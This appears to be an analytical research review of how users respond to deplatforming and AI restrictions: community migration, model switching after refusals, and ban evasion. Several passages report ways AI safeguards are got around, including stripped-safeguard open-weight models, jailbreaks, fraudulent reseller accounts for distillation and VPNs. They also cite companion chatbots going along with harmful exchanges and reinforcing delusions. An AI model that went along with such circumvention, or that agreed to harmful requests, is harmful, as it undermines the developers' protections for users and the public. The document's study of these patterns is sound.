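| More committed people move | Movers already more toxic than stayers | No change | No change |
| The new site has laxer rules | Movers similar to stayers | Sudden rise | Stable at the higher level |
| Members influence one another | Movers similar to stayers | Little change | Continuing rise, largest among people with toxic contacts |

To tell them apart, researchers need to follow the same people from one site to the other and record when their language changes. Even then, influence can be mistaken for the effect of a change in rules, because people adapt quickly to a new place. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) cites research in which newcomers to political subreddits nearly matched the local level of toxicity in their first comments. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) found that the same Reddit users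 were more toxic in some communities than in others.

Personal disposition matters too. According to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), the typical abusive account was more toxic than the local norm in about one in six of its regular communities. Where abusive accounts exceeded the norm, their share of toxic comments was typically about three and a half times the usual share.

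### Suspended users on Gab

*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) followed individuals. The researchers started with 29 million Gab posts from 2016 to 2018 and looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same profile names as the Gab users. Strangers can choose the same name, so the researchers trained a program on hand-checked examples to judge whether two accounts belonged to one person. This left 3,074 people from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit.

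The former Reddit users were more toxic on Gab than they had been on Reddit. The former Twitter users showed no such general shift. About 60% were slightly less toxic on Gab, and 20% were much more toxic. The researchers took these percentages from the overall spread of scores before and after the move, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how many individuals changed. If two people swapped scores, the spread would stay the same. A press release reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Users Banned From Social Platforms Go Elsewhere With Increased Toxicity* leaves out the difference between the two groups and reports a general increase.

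Both groups posted more often each day on Gab, although the former Twitter users' average number of followers fell from 7,764 to 167. The increase is doubtful for the Twitter group. Twitter requires others to delete a suspended account's tweets, so Ali and colleagues relied on public archives. These held about a million of the group's tweets, less than 1% of the total, since its members had averaged more than 51,000 each. If the researchers calculated daily posting from the archived tweets, they underestimated how active these people had been on Twitter. The archives may also favor popular or provocative tweets, which would distort the toxicity scores.

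Ali and colleagues compared people with their own earlier behaviour, so self-selection alone is a poor explanation for the rise among former Reddit users. The rise could still be due to laxer rules, new peers or anger at the suspension. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare these users with people who joined Gab without losing an account elsewhere.

### People who used both Twitter and Gettr

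*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* includes such a comparison, between 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned and 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. The paper calls the second group "matched" because the researchers linked each person's Gettr and Twitter accounts, not because they paired these people with similar banned users.

The ban seems to have made Gettr the banned users' main site without making them unusually active. On an average day, 53% of them were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the matched users, which is the basis for the claim that banned users were five times as active. But 69% of the matched users were active on Twitter on an average day, so the banned users posted on Gettr somewhat less regularly than the matched users posted on Twitter.

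The matched users had a median toxicity score of 0.09 on Twitter, which had the stricter rules, and 0.04 on Gettr. Banned users scored 0.05 on Gettr, not significantly different from the matched users. Moving to a site with laxer rules therefore does not always make people more toxic.

The likely reason is that their opponents were on Twitter. Matched users' tweets were more toxic when they mentioned another account, especially one the users tended to quote with a comment rather than retweet. They tended to quote Democratic politicians this way, and only one of the Democrats they mentioned, Tulsi Gabbard, had a known Gettr account. On Gettr, they mostly talked to people who agreed with them.

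The researchers could not obtain the banned users' old tweets, so they could not tell whether those people had changed. Verified users are also a poor guide to everyone else on Gettr, where unverified users had a median score of 0.17. The destination also matters. Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2021) found in *An Early Look at the Gettr Social Network* that Gettr was less toxic on average than Gab, although its toxicity was rising. A forecaster should therefore ask who is already on the new site, and whether newcomers would have anyone to fight with, before predicting that they will become more abusive.

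### Measuring everyone on Reddit

Researchers can also deal with differences in sites' rules by measuring everyone on one site. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) compared people who used both Reddit and fringe sites after a community ban with people who used only Reddit. It scored only what they wrote on Reddit. Toxicity rose by 68% on average among those who also used fringe sites, a net increase of 23% relative to the Reddit-only group.

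Laxer rules elsewhere cannot directly explain this difference, because both groups were posting under Reddit's rules. The groups also grew further apart over time, as they would if people were picking up habits on the fringe sites. But the people who looked for a fringe site may already have been getting angrier. Researchers could tell these explanations apart if a site admitted applicants by lottery, because the accepted and rejected applicants would be alike at the start.

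Some people become more toxic after a ban without leaving the platform. Among the 13,963 core users who remained active on Reddit after the 2020 mass ban, Cima and colleagues found a minority who became much more toxic, and they attribute the change to resentment. The effect was strong among former members of r/The_Donald but barely visible among those of r/soyboys. Some of these users may also have joined fringe sites, but anger at the ban could produce the same change in people who used only Reddit.

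### Supporters who stayed on Twitter

On 10 August 2018, Twitter removed 133 accounts linked to the Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street violence. Researchers had saved the accounts' follower lists a month earlier, which let them study supporters who kept their own accounts. They collected more than 12 million tweets that 9,728 of these followers posted in the year before the ban and the year after it. They used the trends from before the ban to estimate what each week's figures would have been without it.

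The supporters mostly kept promoting the same ideas. The share of their links that led to right-wing and conspiracy sites did not change significantly. Neither did the share of their posts that contained hateful language or the group's slogans. But the group's hashtags fell by 3.7 percentage points as a share of all tweets with hashtags.

Supporters also retweeted one another less and outsiders more, mostly on subjects such as Donald Trump, patriotism and the media. The researchers describe this as adaptation and emphasise that supporters remained attached to the group. But they used retweeting among supporters as a measure of cohesion, and by that measure the group became less cohesive. None of their results suggests that the ban made the remaining supporters more extreme.

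The followers who remained in the sample may have been milder than the original following. The researchers had to exclude 16,289 followers whose accounts were private or whom Twitter later suspended, and these probably included many of the most committed. The group also faced pressures besides the ban. Its founder resigned as leader that November, and several members faced prosecution over a fight in October.

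### How newcomers changed Voat

People who move can also change the communities they join. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studied six of Voat's general-interest communities, including v/funny and v/gaming, through four Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. Average toxicity in these communities rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in 2018, then levelled off.

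The researchers divide this history into two periods. During what they call the hostile takeover, from 2015 to 2018, so many newcomers arrived that they could mostly talk to one another. They formed a parallel community around the old one without needing to win over its leading members. In most months, fewer than 5% of newcomers had enough connections to rank among the best-connected tenth of existing users.

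The toxic equilibrium began after Reddit banned the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening in September 2018. Most QAnon followers went to their own communities, so fewer newcomers joined the general ones. The newcomers who did join mixed with existing users, many of whom had arrived after earlier bans and had already made toxic language normal. By then, the general communities no longer had a distinct elite for newcomers to bypass.

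Tomašević and colleagues measured the mixing with an index:

(E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of links between newcomers and existing users, and I is the number within either group. A link means that one person commented on another's post. The index is −1 if the groups never interact and +1 if people interact only with the other group. It fell from −0.35 in 2015 to −0.66 in August 2018, then rose to about +0.05 by early 2020.

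The index also depends on group size. If 80% of users are newcomers and everyone links at random, 32% of links cross between the groups and 68% do not, which gives an index of −0.36. Newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, so the starting value is weak evidence of separation. The fall to −0.66 is harder to explain by group size.

The proposed explanation for the second regime is also uncertain. In most of the series, the mixing changed in or soon after October 2018, which fits that explanation. But the existing users' hierarchy changed most sharply in July 2015, so the loss of a distinct elite may not explain why newcomers began to mix three years later. Toxicity did not change at the same time across the six communities.

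Laxer rules alone are unlikely to explain the rise in toxicity, because Voat had been permissive from the start. Toxicity also varied between communities. Over the whole period, it averaged 0.229 in v/funny, compared with 0.127 in its Reddit counterpart, but v/technology and its Reddit counterpart were almost the same, at 0.136 and 0.133. Who took part and what they discussed also seem to have affected toxicity.

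Tomašević and colleagues treat their findings as descriptive. They could not tell which newcomers came from banned subreddits, so toxic arrivals may simply have replaced milder users who left. Tracking people who joined Voat before June 2015 would help show whether the newcomers changed those earlier users.

These studies do not support a general rule that deplatforming makes people more extreme. Toxicity rose among former Reddit users on Gab, and among members of r/The_Donald and r/GreatAwakening who moved. But people who used both Gettr and Twitter were less toxic on Gettr, and the Proud Boys' remaining supporters showed no increase in hateful language. A forecaster can expect people who move to be more extreme than those who stay, but needs evidence about the specific community and its destination to predict that they will become more extreme after moving.

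### Moving to a less restricted AI model

AI users can also move to models with looser rules. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Some companion chatbots are permissive too. In conversations examined in *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), users started most of the harmful exchanges, and the chatbots went along with them in 45–70% of cases.

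A model that refuses less can produce more harmful material even if the person using it doesn't change. Suppose someone makes the same ten forbidden requests every month. If the old model refuses nine and the new one refuses none, the number of harmful answers rises from one to ten. Researchers therefore have to count requests rather than answers to find out whether people change after a switch.

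Self-selection probably carries over to model restrictions too, since the people who most want the restricted output have the strongest reason to switch. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, show that a change in who uses a service can look like a change in behaviour. They followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individuals changed little, while changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because newer users differed from earlier ones. If requests on a permissive service become more extreme, new arrivals are the most likely explanation. However, the Copilot data cover everyday tasks, and individuals' harmful requests may change more over time.

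Peer influence requires a community, and most people who talk privately to a chatbot don't have one. Some AI users do, such as members of deepfake forums and of the subreddits covered in *Technically Love* (2026), a study of how people discuss romance with AI. Some of these subreddits have names, such as CharacterAIrunaways and Replika_uncensored, which suggest that members share an interest in leaving a restricted service or avoiding its filters. The evidence on peer influence from social media is more relevant to these groups than to someone who switches models alone.

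The model itself might also influence its user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined how users and chatbots strengthen each other's false beliefs, and found that the strongest effect was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. A chatbot that has agreed with a delusion may therefore keep agreeing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reported an experiment in which the way a model responded to a request accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. A permissive model might change what people consider acceptable, but the experiment measured people's opinions, not their later requests.

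No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to follow people's requests after they switch to a less restricted model. The closest, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), includes 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in public chat logs. Their phrasing of requests had settled, but after the switch it varied about as much as a new user's. This suggests that changing models can disturb habits. However, these people chose a newer model rather than a less restricted one, and the study analysed how they phrased requests rather than what they wanted.

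Studying people who use several models at once would allow a better test. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) describes users who divide their work among chatbots, so researchers could compare one person's requests to a strict model and a permissive one, much as the Gettr researchers compared posts on two sites. They would need to count requests across all the models, because *ShareChat* (2025) found that people bring different tasks to different chatbots. A forbidden request on the new model may be one the person used to send to the old one. Without such a study, the claim that people become more extreme after moving is untested for AI, and a forecaster should not assume that switching models will make anyone's requests worse.

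## Estimating how many AI users will switch to another model

When a model refuses a request, the user can take it to a model that will answer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates how this affects competition between models. It uses votes from LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but they also refused more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests.

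If every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, the market could become more concentrated in favor of proprietary models. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on whether rivals refuse the same requests. When only one developer refuses a kind of request, its users can switch to many other models, but when its main rivals already refuse it, the remaining alternatives are mostly open-source models.

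### Turning votes into market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino used a discrete choice model, a statistical method for predicting which of several options people will pick. Their model covers both whether users make a risky request and which model they choose, given that some may refuse it. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) applied a similar method to 115,396 LMArena votes. Their study shows how the method works, although it examined differences in taste rather than refusals.

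The researchers first describe each answer by features that may matter to a user, such as its accuracy, its length and the model that wrote it. They give each feature a weight and add up the results to get the answer's utility, a score for how much the user should like it. People don't always pick the answer with the higher score, so the method also allows for chance. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then:

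P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

V_A and V_B are the utilities of the two answers. If they are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%, and if V_A is one point higher, it is 73%. Researchers use a computer to find the weights that best explain the votes. They can then change an input, such as how often one model refuses, and recalculate every model's share.

The simplest version assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so it divides departing users among the rival models according to their existing shares. Suppose three models have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, and the largest loses four percentage points after a new refusal. The simple version gives three of those points to the second model and one to the third, even if only the third answers the refused requests. Fradkin and colleagues let tastes vary between people, which makes the predictions of where users will go more realistic.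 When they matched each user and request to the best of ten models, no model was best in more than 29% of cases.

Under the same formula, people can strongly dislike refusals and still prefer the model that makes them. Suppose one model's answers are half a point better than a rival's, and a refusal lowers its score by three points. A user prefers the model 62% of the time when it answers and 8% of the time when it refuses. If it refuses 2% of that person's requests, the user prefers it 61% of the time overall. If it refuses half of them, that falls to 35%. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of each person's requests a restriction affects.

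LMArena votes probably overstate how many people would switch. Voters see both answers side by side and give up nothing by choosing the rival's. A customer who prefers the rival has to open another account, and may lose saved history or pay for a second subscription.

### What people do after a refusal

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how much users dislike refusals, using nearly 50,000 comparisons from the same website. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, while refusals because the model lacked the ability or information won 16%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their direct comparisons with ordinary answers. Voters were more tolerant when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.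 New refusals of fiction or humour may therefore drive away a larger share of the affected users than new refusals of plainly dangerous requests.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to examine what people did after a refusal. Simply comparing refused and answered users would mislead, because people who make risky requests tend to stop sooner whatever the model replies. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment and checked whether the user sent another message.

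The study covered 15 models, some in more than one set of conversations, and produced 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for risky requests made a large difference for some models. For Koala, an early open model, it reduced the gap between refused and answered users from 21 points to 3.

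The effect also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced further messages by 7.6 points in general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky requests. Some people keep trying after a refusal. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

If a refusal makes at most 17 more people in 100 end a conversation, the share who abandon the service after a single refusal is presumably much smaller, because people can end a conversation and still return. Repeated refusals could lead more people to leave, but Kireyev did not measure whether people came back later. The people in these logs were also disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

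### Anthropic's limits on agent tools

Anthropic's restrictions on outside agent tools show how quickly users can get an alternative. In January 2026, the company blocked programs that posed as Claude Code, its own coding tool, to run on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. VentureBeat reported that this disrupted the work of OpenCode users, who relied on an open-source coding agent. They could still use Claude through Claude Code or by paying for each use, so they mainly lost a low price. One user estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 at Anthropic's per-use rates, compared with $200 for its Max subscription.

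OpenCode's developers responded almost immediately by launching their own $200 plan, which reportedly accessed Claude through a business connection. They also said they were working with OpenAI to let subscribers to its coding agent, Codex, use their plans in OpenCode. Users could then switch models and keep using OpenCode.

Anthropic had similarly cut off most of the Claude capacity of Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini as an alternative and let users connect their own paid access to Claude. Its paying customers regained direct access to Claude some weeks later.

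In April 2026 Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw and similar tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reported that people could keep using these tools with Claude if they paid for their usage, and that some were exploring models they could run on their own computers. OpenClaw's creator, whom OpenAI had hired, shared workarounds. In May Anthropic partly reversed the change by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. Many replies to Anthropic's announcement were hostile, and some people claimed to be switching to Codex.

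We can't tell from those replies how many people switched. The best public figures on Claude's overall use come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that surveyed US adults with the polling company Ipsos in March and April. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in the first survey, 4.4% in the second and 4.3% in the third. A mass departure in April is therefore unlikely, but we can learn little from these figures about the people who lost something. If one in 50 Claude users had relied on OpenClaw and all of them had left, the national figure would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

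The episode is therefore more useful for predicting how quickly users will switch than how many will. The moderators of r/The_Donald spent months preparing and advertising a new site, while OpenCode's users had another option within days. The toolmakers did some of the work that leaders do in a banned community. By adding a rival model or making it the default, they can redirect many people who would not have looked for one themselves.

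### Character.AI's teenagers and adults

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day, then reduce the limit until the ban took effect. The company planned to offer them other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. Teenagers who wanted to keep chatting had nearly four weeks to find another service, or they could try to pass the new age checks as adults.

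No public traffic or download figures appear to show how many teenagers switched to another service after the Character.AI ban. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the service had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, but that figure doesn't separate teenagers from adults. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 3% of US adults used Character.AI in February 2026, including 7% of those under 30. That survey excluded minors, and a single survey can't measure change over time.

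Adult users protested in 2026 after several changes. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes new advertisements, tighter limits on free use, more filters, age checks and the replacement of popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. A feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative. Five subreddits focused on protesting or finding alternatives.

Such subreddits can help people agree on where to go, but their posts can't show how many people left. Claims of mass migration on websites that promote rival companion apps are even weaker evidence, because those sites benefit when readers believe everyone is leaving. Even a reliable count of the people who left would not show whether they did so because of the filters, the advertisements or the new models.

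Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the company's court filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Neither source shows that the restrictions drove users away or caused the bankruptcy.

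The company's income is also a poor guide to how many people left. In 2025 it was earning about $30 million a year, mostly from subscriptions at $9.99 a month. That would correspond to roughly 250,000 subscribers, or a little over 1% of its monthly users. Many people on free accounts could have left with little direct effect on subscription income.

### Replika and Soulmate

After the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users could stay, but their companions no longer behaved as they expected. The company later restored the feature for existing customers, which gave those who had waited a reason to remain. A count of departures taken soon after the removal could therefore have included people who later came back.

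Soulmate closed, so all its users had to leave. The closure can help explain where people go, but not how many would leave a service that stayed open. Only the users who tried to recreate their companion elsewhere should count as migrants.

To recreate a companion, a user has to describe the character's personality and their history together to the new model, which may still respond differently. This effort can discourage even people with much weaker attachments from switching. In *One Is Not Enough*, a participant who talked to Gemini about birds did not want to spend a day teaching Claude about his interests.

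### Using several services at once

Many AI users already have an alternative when a restriction takes effect, but estimates of how many differ greatly because studies count different things. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from technology-focused online communities and professional networks in late 2025. *GenAI Chatbots* (Apptopia, 2026) uses data on phone apps and counts a person as using an app only if they open it at least five times in a month.

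| What counts as using several services | People covered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having tried a second assistant | US users of AI assistants | About 80% | Zou |
| Using at least two models in six months | Mostly technology enthusiasts and professionals | 82% | Awan and colleagues |
| Having different main services for different tasks | US users of AI assistants | About 43% | Zou |
| Opening at least two chatbot apps five times a month | US users of chatbot apps | 14% | Apptopia |

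The 14% is probably too low for this purpose, because it misses people who use ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work. The 80% is too high, because many people try a service once and never return. The 43% is the most relevant figure for forecasting whether users will move one kind of request. It ranges from 38% among people who mainly use Gemini to 51% among those who mainly use Claude. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of the people Zou surveyed, but the main choice for 33% of coding tasks. A restriction on coding could therefore affect Claude much more than its overall share suggests.

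People who start using a second AI service don't always use the first one less. Apptopia compared the time people spent in their old app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. But Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, and Grok users who downloaded either ChatGPT or Claude, spent more time in their old app than before. They may have downloaded the second app because they were becoming more interested in AI generally. Even so, a rise in a rival's downloads after a restriction is poor evidence that users have left.

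Looser rules attract some users. Awan and colleagues found that content policy was a distinctive reason for choosing Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and that content filtering was among the most common frustrations with all the services. But despite its permissive reputation, Grok's daily US app users fell by 28% between April and June 2026, according to Apptopia, and the people leaving seem to have been mainly casual users.

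Many people also leave chatbot apps without any new restriction. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reported churn rates (the share of users who stop using an app) of 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for both Claude and Grok. ChatGPT's share of global users fell below half in March 2026 and reached 46.4% by the end of May, according to figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. A forecaster who attributed all such losses to the latest restriction would greatly overestimate its effect.

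### Moving to an open-weight model

Open-weight models are an obvious alternative for people who want material that other models refuse to produce. There appears to be no reliable count of how many people have switched to one because of a restriction. Download totals can't be used as that count, because one person may download many models and automated systems download them too.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use the best-known families of these models. Among the technology-minded users Awan and colleagues surveyed, 24% had used DeepSeek in the past six months, 13% Mistral and 12% Llama. In Zou's broader sample, about 10% had used DeepSeek in the past month, but only 0.6% relied on it as their main assistant. Many probably used a company's own app or website, where the company can still refuse requests and close accounts, so the share who run such models themselves must be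 smaller.

Running a capable model at home takes suitable hardware and some technical skill. Other companies also host open-weight models, which removes most of that work but leaves the user subject to the host's rules. Trying a jailbreak on a familiar model may be easier than either. People are most likely to switch if they often want the refused output and can accept lower quality, which fits Kireyev and Vitorino's finding that weaker open-source models compete mainly for risky requests. Most other users are unlikely to give up a better model over a few refused answers.

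### Switching without a group

Someone who leaves a banned subreddit on their own may find the new site empty. Suppose a community has 100 members, each willing to move if at least 30 others do. If nobody organises the move, they may all stay where they are, but a trusted moderator who announces a destination could persuade all 100 to go. This helps to explain why few members of some communities reached the main new site, while as many as half may have in others.

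An AI user who switches alone doesn't have to coordinate with a community. The decision should depend more on how often the person needs the restricted output and how good the alternatives are. Migration rates from poorly prepared communities could therefore underestimate how many AI users will switch, while rates from well-prepared communities could overestimate it, because most AI users can keep using the restricted model.

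People who switch individually are also harder to count. If 1,000 people split evenly among five services, a study of any one service will find only 200 of them. If they keep their old accounts for other tasks, the original developer may see no departures. A good estimate has to distinguish people who send some requests elsewhere from those who leave completely.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 20,000 of them regularly make a kind of request that it starts to refuse. If 43% of them already divide their tasks between services, about 8,600 people could send the refused requests to another service they already use. With Apptopia's stricter measure of 14%, the number is 2,800. The true number may be higher than either, because people who often meet refusals have more reason to keep a second service. These figures only estimate how many people could switch easily, since some of them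 will drop the request instead.

After community bans, 4% of r/FatPeopleHate users and 20% of r/GreatAwakening users left Reddit altogether for Voat. These are the closest figures from such bans for estimating how many people would leave a chatbot completely. If the same shares of the 20,000 affected users left, the chatbot would lose 800 to 4,000 people, or 0.08% to 0.4% of all its users. The lower end is more plausible for an ordinary new refusal, because the chatbot is still useful for everything else. A developer would struggle to distinguish such a loss from normal turnover.

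The estimate should be higher when the restriction affects most of what a person does with the service, as it did for people who paid for Claude mainly to run OpenClaw, and when a toolmaker offers a replacement that needs almost no new set-up. Character.AI's under-18s need a different calculation because the company's rules did not let them keep chatting. The number who lose access depends mainly on how well the age checks work, but it is uncertain how many of them will find another chatbot instead of giving up.

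## Estimating how many will get around the restriction

Some people get around a restriction instead of switching services or giving up. They open a new account, hide which country they are in or use a jailbreak, and carry on much as before. They are hard to count because those who succeed usually go unnoticed.

### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

The most detailed evidence on ban evasion comes from Wikipedia, which keeps records of people its moderators have caught using several accounts. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) began with 18,707 groups of accounts, each traced to a single person or organisation. Within each group, they looked for a banned account and a new one created after the ban. They kept only the first such pair from each group, which left 8,551 pairs.

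In the life cycle they describe, moderators ban an account, its owner opens a new one, and moderators ban that one too. Half of the new accounts appeared within about four days and 20 hours of the ban, although some people waited months or years. The new accounts were active for a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the old ones. Owners made fewer edits in total with their new accounts, but more per day.

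Users who later evaded their bans had behaved differently from other banned users even before they were banned. They had been active for a median of 18 days and had typically made 15 edits across seven pages, compared with four hours and three edits to one page for the others. They also swore less and were less likely to have an offensive username. Many of the short-lived accounts probably belonged to casual vandals, while the evaders had spent time on particular pages and had a reason to return.

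Part of this difference may come from how moderators catch evaders. They can match a new account to an old one more easily when the old one left many edits to compare. Someone who defaced one page and returned a week later to deface another would be hard to recognise, and the study would count that person as a non-evader.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which banned users would return. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen evader higher than a randomly chosen non-evader. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The program reached 0.78, or 0.72 using editing history alone. Wording alone gave 0.56 and dates alone 0.49, little or no better than guessing. An AI developer about to close accounts may therefore be able to predict evasion better from how much each person used the service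 than from how they wrote.

The program can rank banned users by risk, but the overall evasion rate has to come from another source. The share of flagged users who will evade depends on that rate, so an AUC of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of them will. Suppose the developer sets a threshold that catches 60% of evaders and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, which is roughly what this AUC allows. If 200 of 1,000 banned users are evaders, the program flags 280 people, and 120 of them (43%) are evaders. If only ten are evaders, it flags 204 people, and six of them (3%) are evaders.

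### Why caught evaders cannot supply the rate

The Wikipedia study can't be used to estimate what share of banned users evade their bans, because its data includes evaders only if moderators recognised their new accounts and banned them. It leaves out people who returned and behaved well or disguised themselves well. The number of non-evaders doesn't help either, because the researchers chose to compare about 120 of them with each evader.

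The estimated share of banned accounts whose users evade the ban depends on which accounts are counted. The 8,551 pairs equal 0.6% of Wikipedia's 1.35 million records of banned accounts. After the researchers removed known multiple accounts, automatic blocks and some others, 55,027 accounts remained. The evaders make up 13% of the total when they are added to those accounts.

Adjusting for the evaders that moderators miss makes the estimate less reliable. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit statistic that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. Multiplying the Wikipedia count by ten would turn the 0.6% into 6% and the 13% into 134%, which is impossible. The Reddit figure also may not apply to Wikipedia, because Reddit's volunteer moderators cannot see technical details, such as network addresses, that help to link accounts.

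To estimate the rate properly, a company would have to take a random sample of the people it bans and look for all of them, including those who cause no more trouble. No AI developer appears to have published such an estimate.

### Banned AI accounts that came back

The cases developers have published are ones they detected, sometimes late. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025, eight months before that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the account, so it is unclear how long the system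 had missed it.

Wikipedia editors can notice when a new account writes like a banned editor they remember. ChatGPT users can't see each other's private conversations, so the company has to detect returning users almost entirely on its own. AI developers may therefore miss a larger share of evaders than social platforms do, and a low count of detected returning accounts is weak evidence that few people return.

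Organised groups also come back after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Stop News, a Russian influence operation that the company had disrupted in 2024. The operators returned with new accounts and wrote for the same fake news outlets, but they made fewer images with OpenAI's models and used other companies' tools to produce videos. Because they both evaded a ban and switched models, a forecaster who counts each person as doing only one or the other will miscount them. In another case, people behind a network of accounts on X kept posting after OpenAI had closed their ChatGPT accounts.

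Companies can also make a business of evading restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect material for training their own models. Such companies buy access from resellers, who replace each account that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

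The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many people are getting around a restriction. Counting accounts would give 24,000 evaders when there were three companies. It could also miss a reseller's other customers, who may never open their own accounts.

Determined users also get past country-wide blocks. China had banned ChatGPT by early 2023, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated there.

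Most of these cases involve people with money, staff or a strong motive, and developers investigate them because they are dangerous. The cases show that account bans and country blocks can fail repeatedly against such people, but are little help in estimating what an ordinary customer does after losing an account.

### When Italy lost access to ChatGPT

Evidence about ordinary users comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from other European Union countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a person appear to be in another country, were 52 points above this estimate on a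 100-point scale. The increase faded over the next three days.

The scale shows how popular a topic is relative to other searches in the same country, so it cannot be converted into a number of people. A search also doesn't prove that someone got around the restriction. Search interest would fade quickly whether most people soon found a working VPN or soon gave up. Tor, a network that hides where its users are, provides some evidence of actual use. The number of Italians using its harder-to-detect entry points, called bridges, rose by roughly a tenth and stayed higher all week.

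Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and 6,400 in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. The researchers conclude that programmers lost time looking for a way around it and then found one.

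That is plausible, but the recovery could have other explanations. Teams may have postponed a few releases and then managed without ChatGPT. Only about 2.4% of these users made a release on an average day, and wider measures of coding activity did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

*The Unintended Consequences* was an early analysis, and later research on the same ban also treats circumvention as a problem for measurement. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that programmers could get around the ban immediately and that people shared guides online. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity initially fell by 8.7%, and explains that people who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN would make the measured effect too small. In the simplest case:

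measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people who lost access

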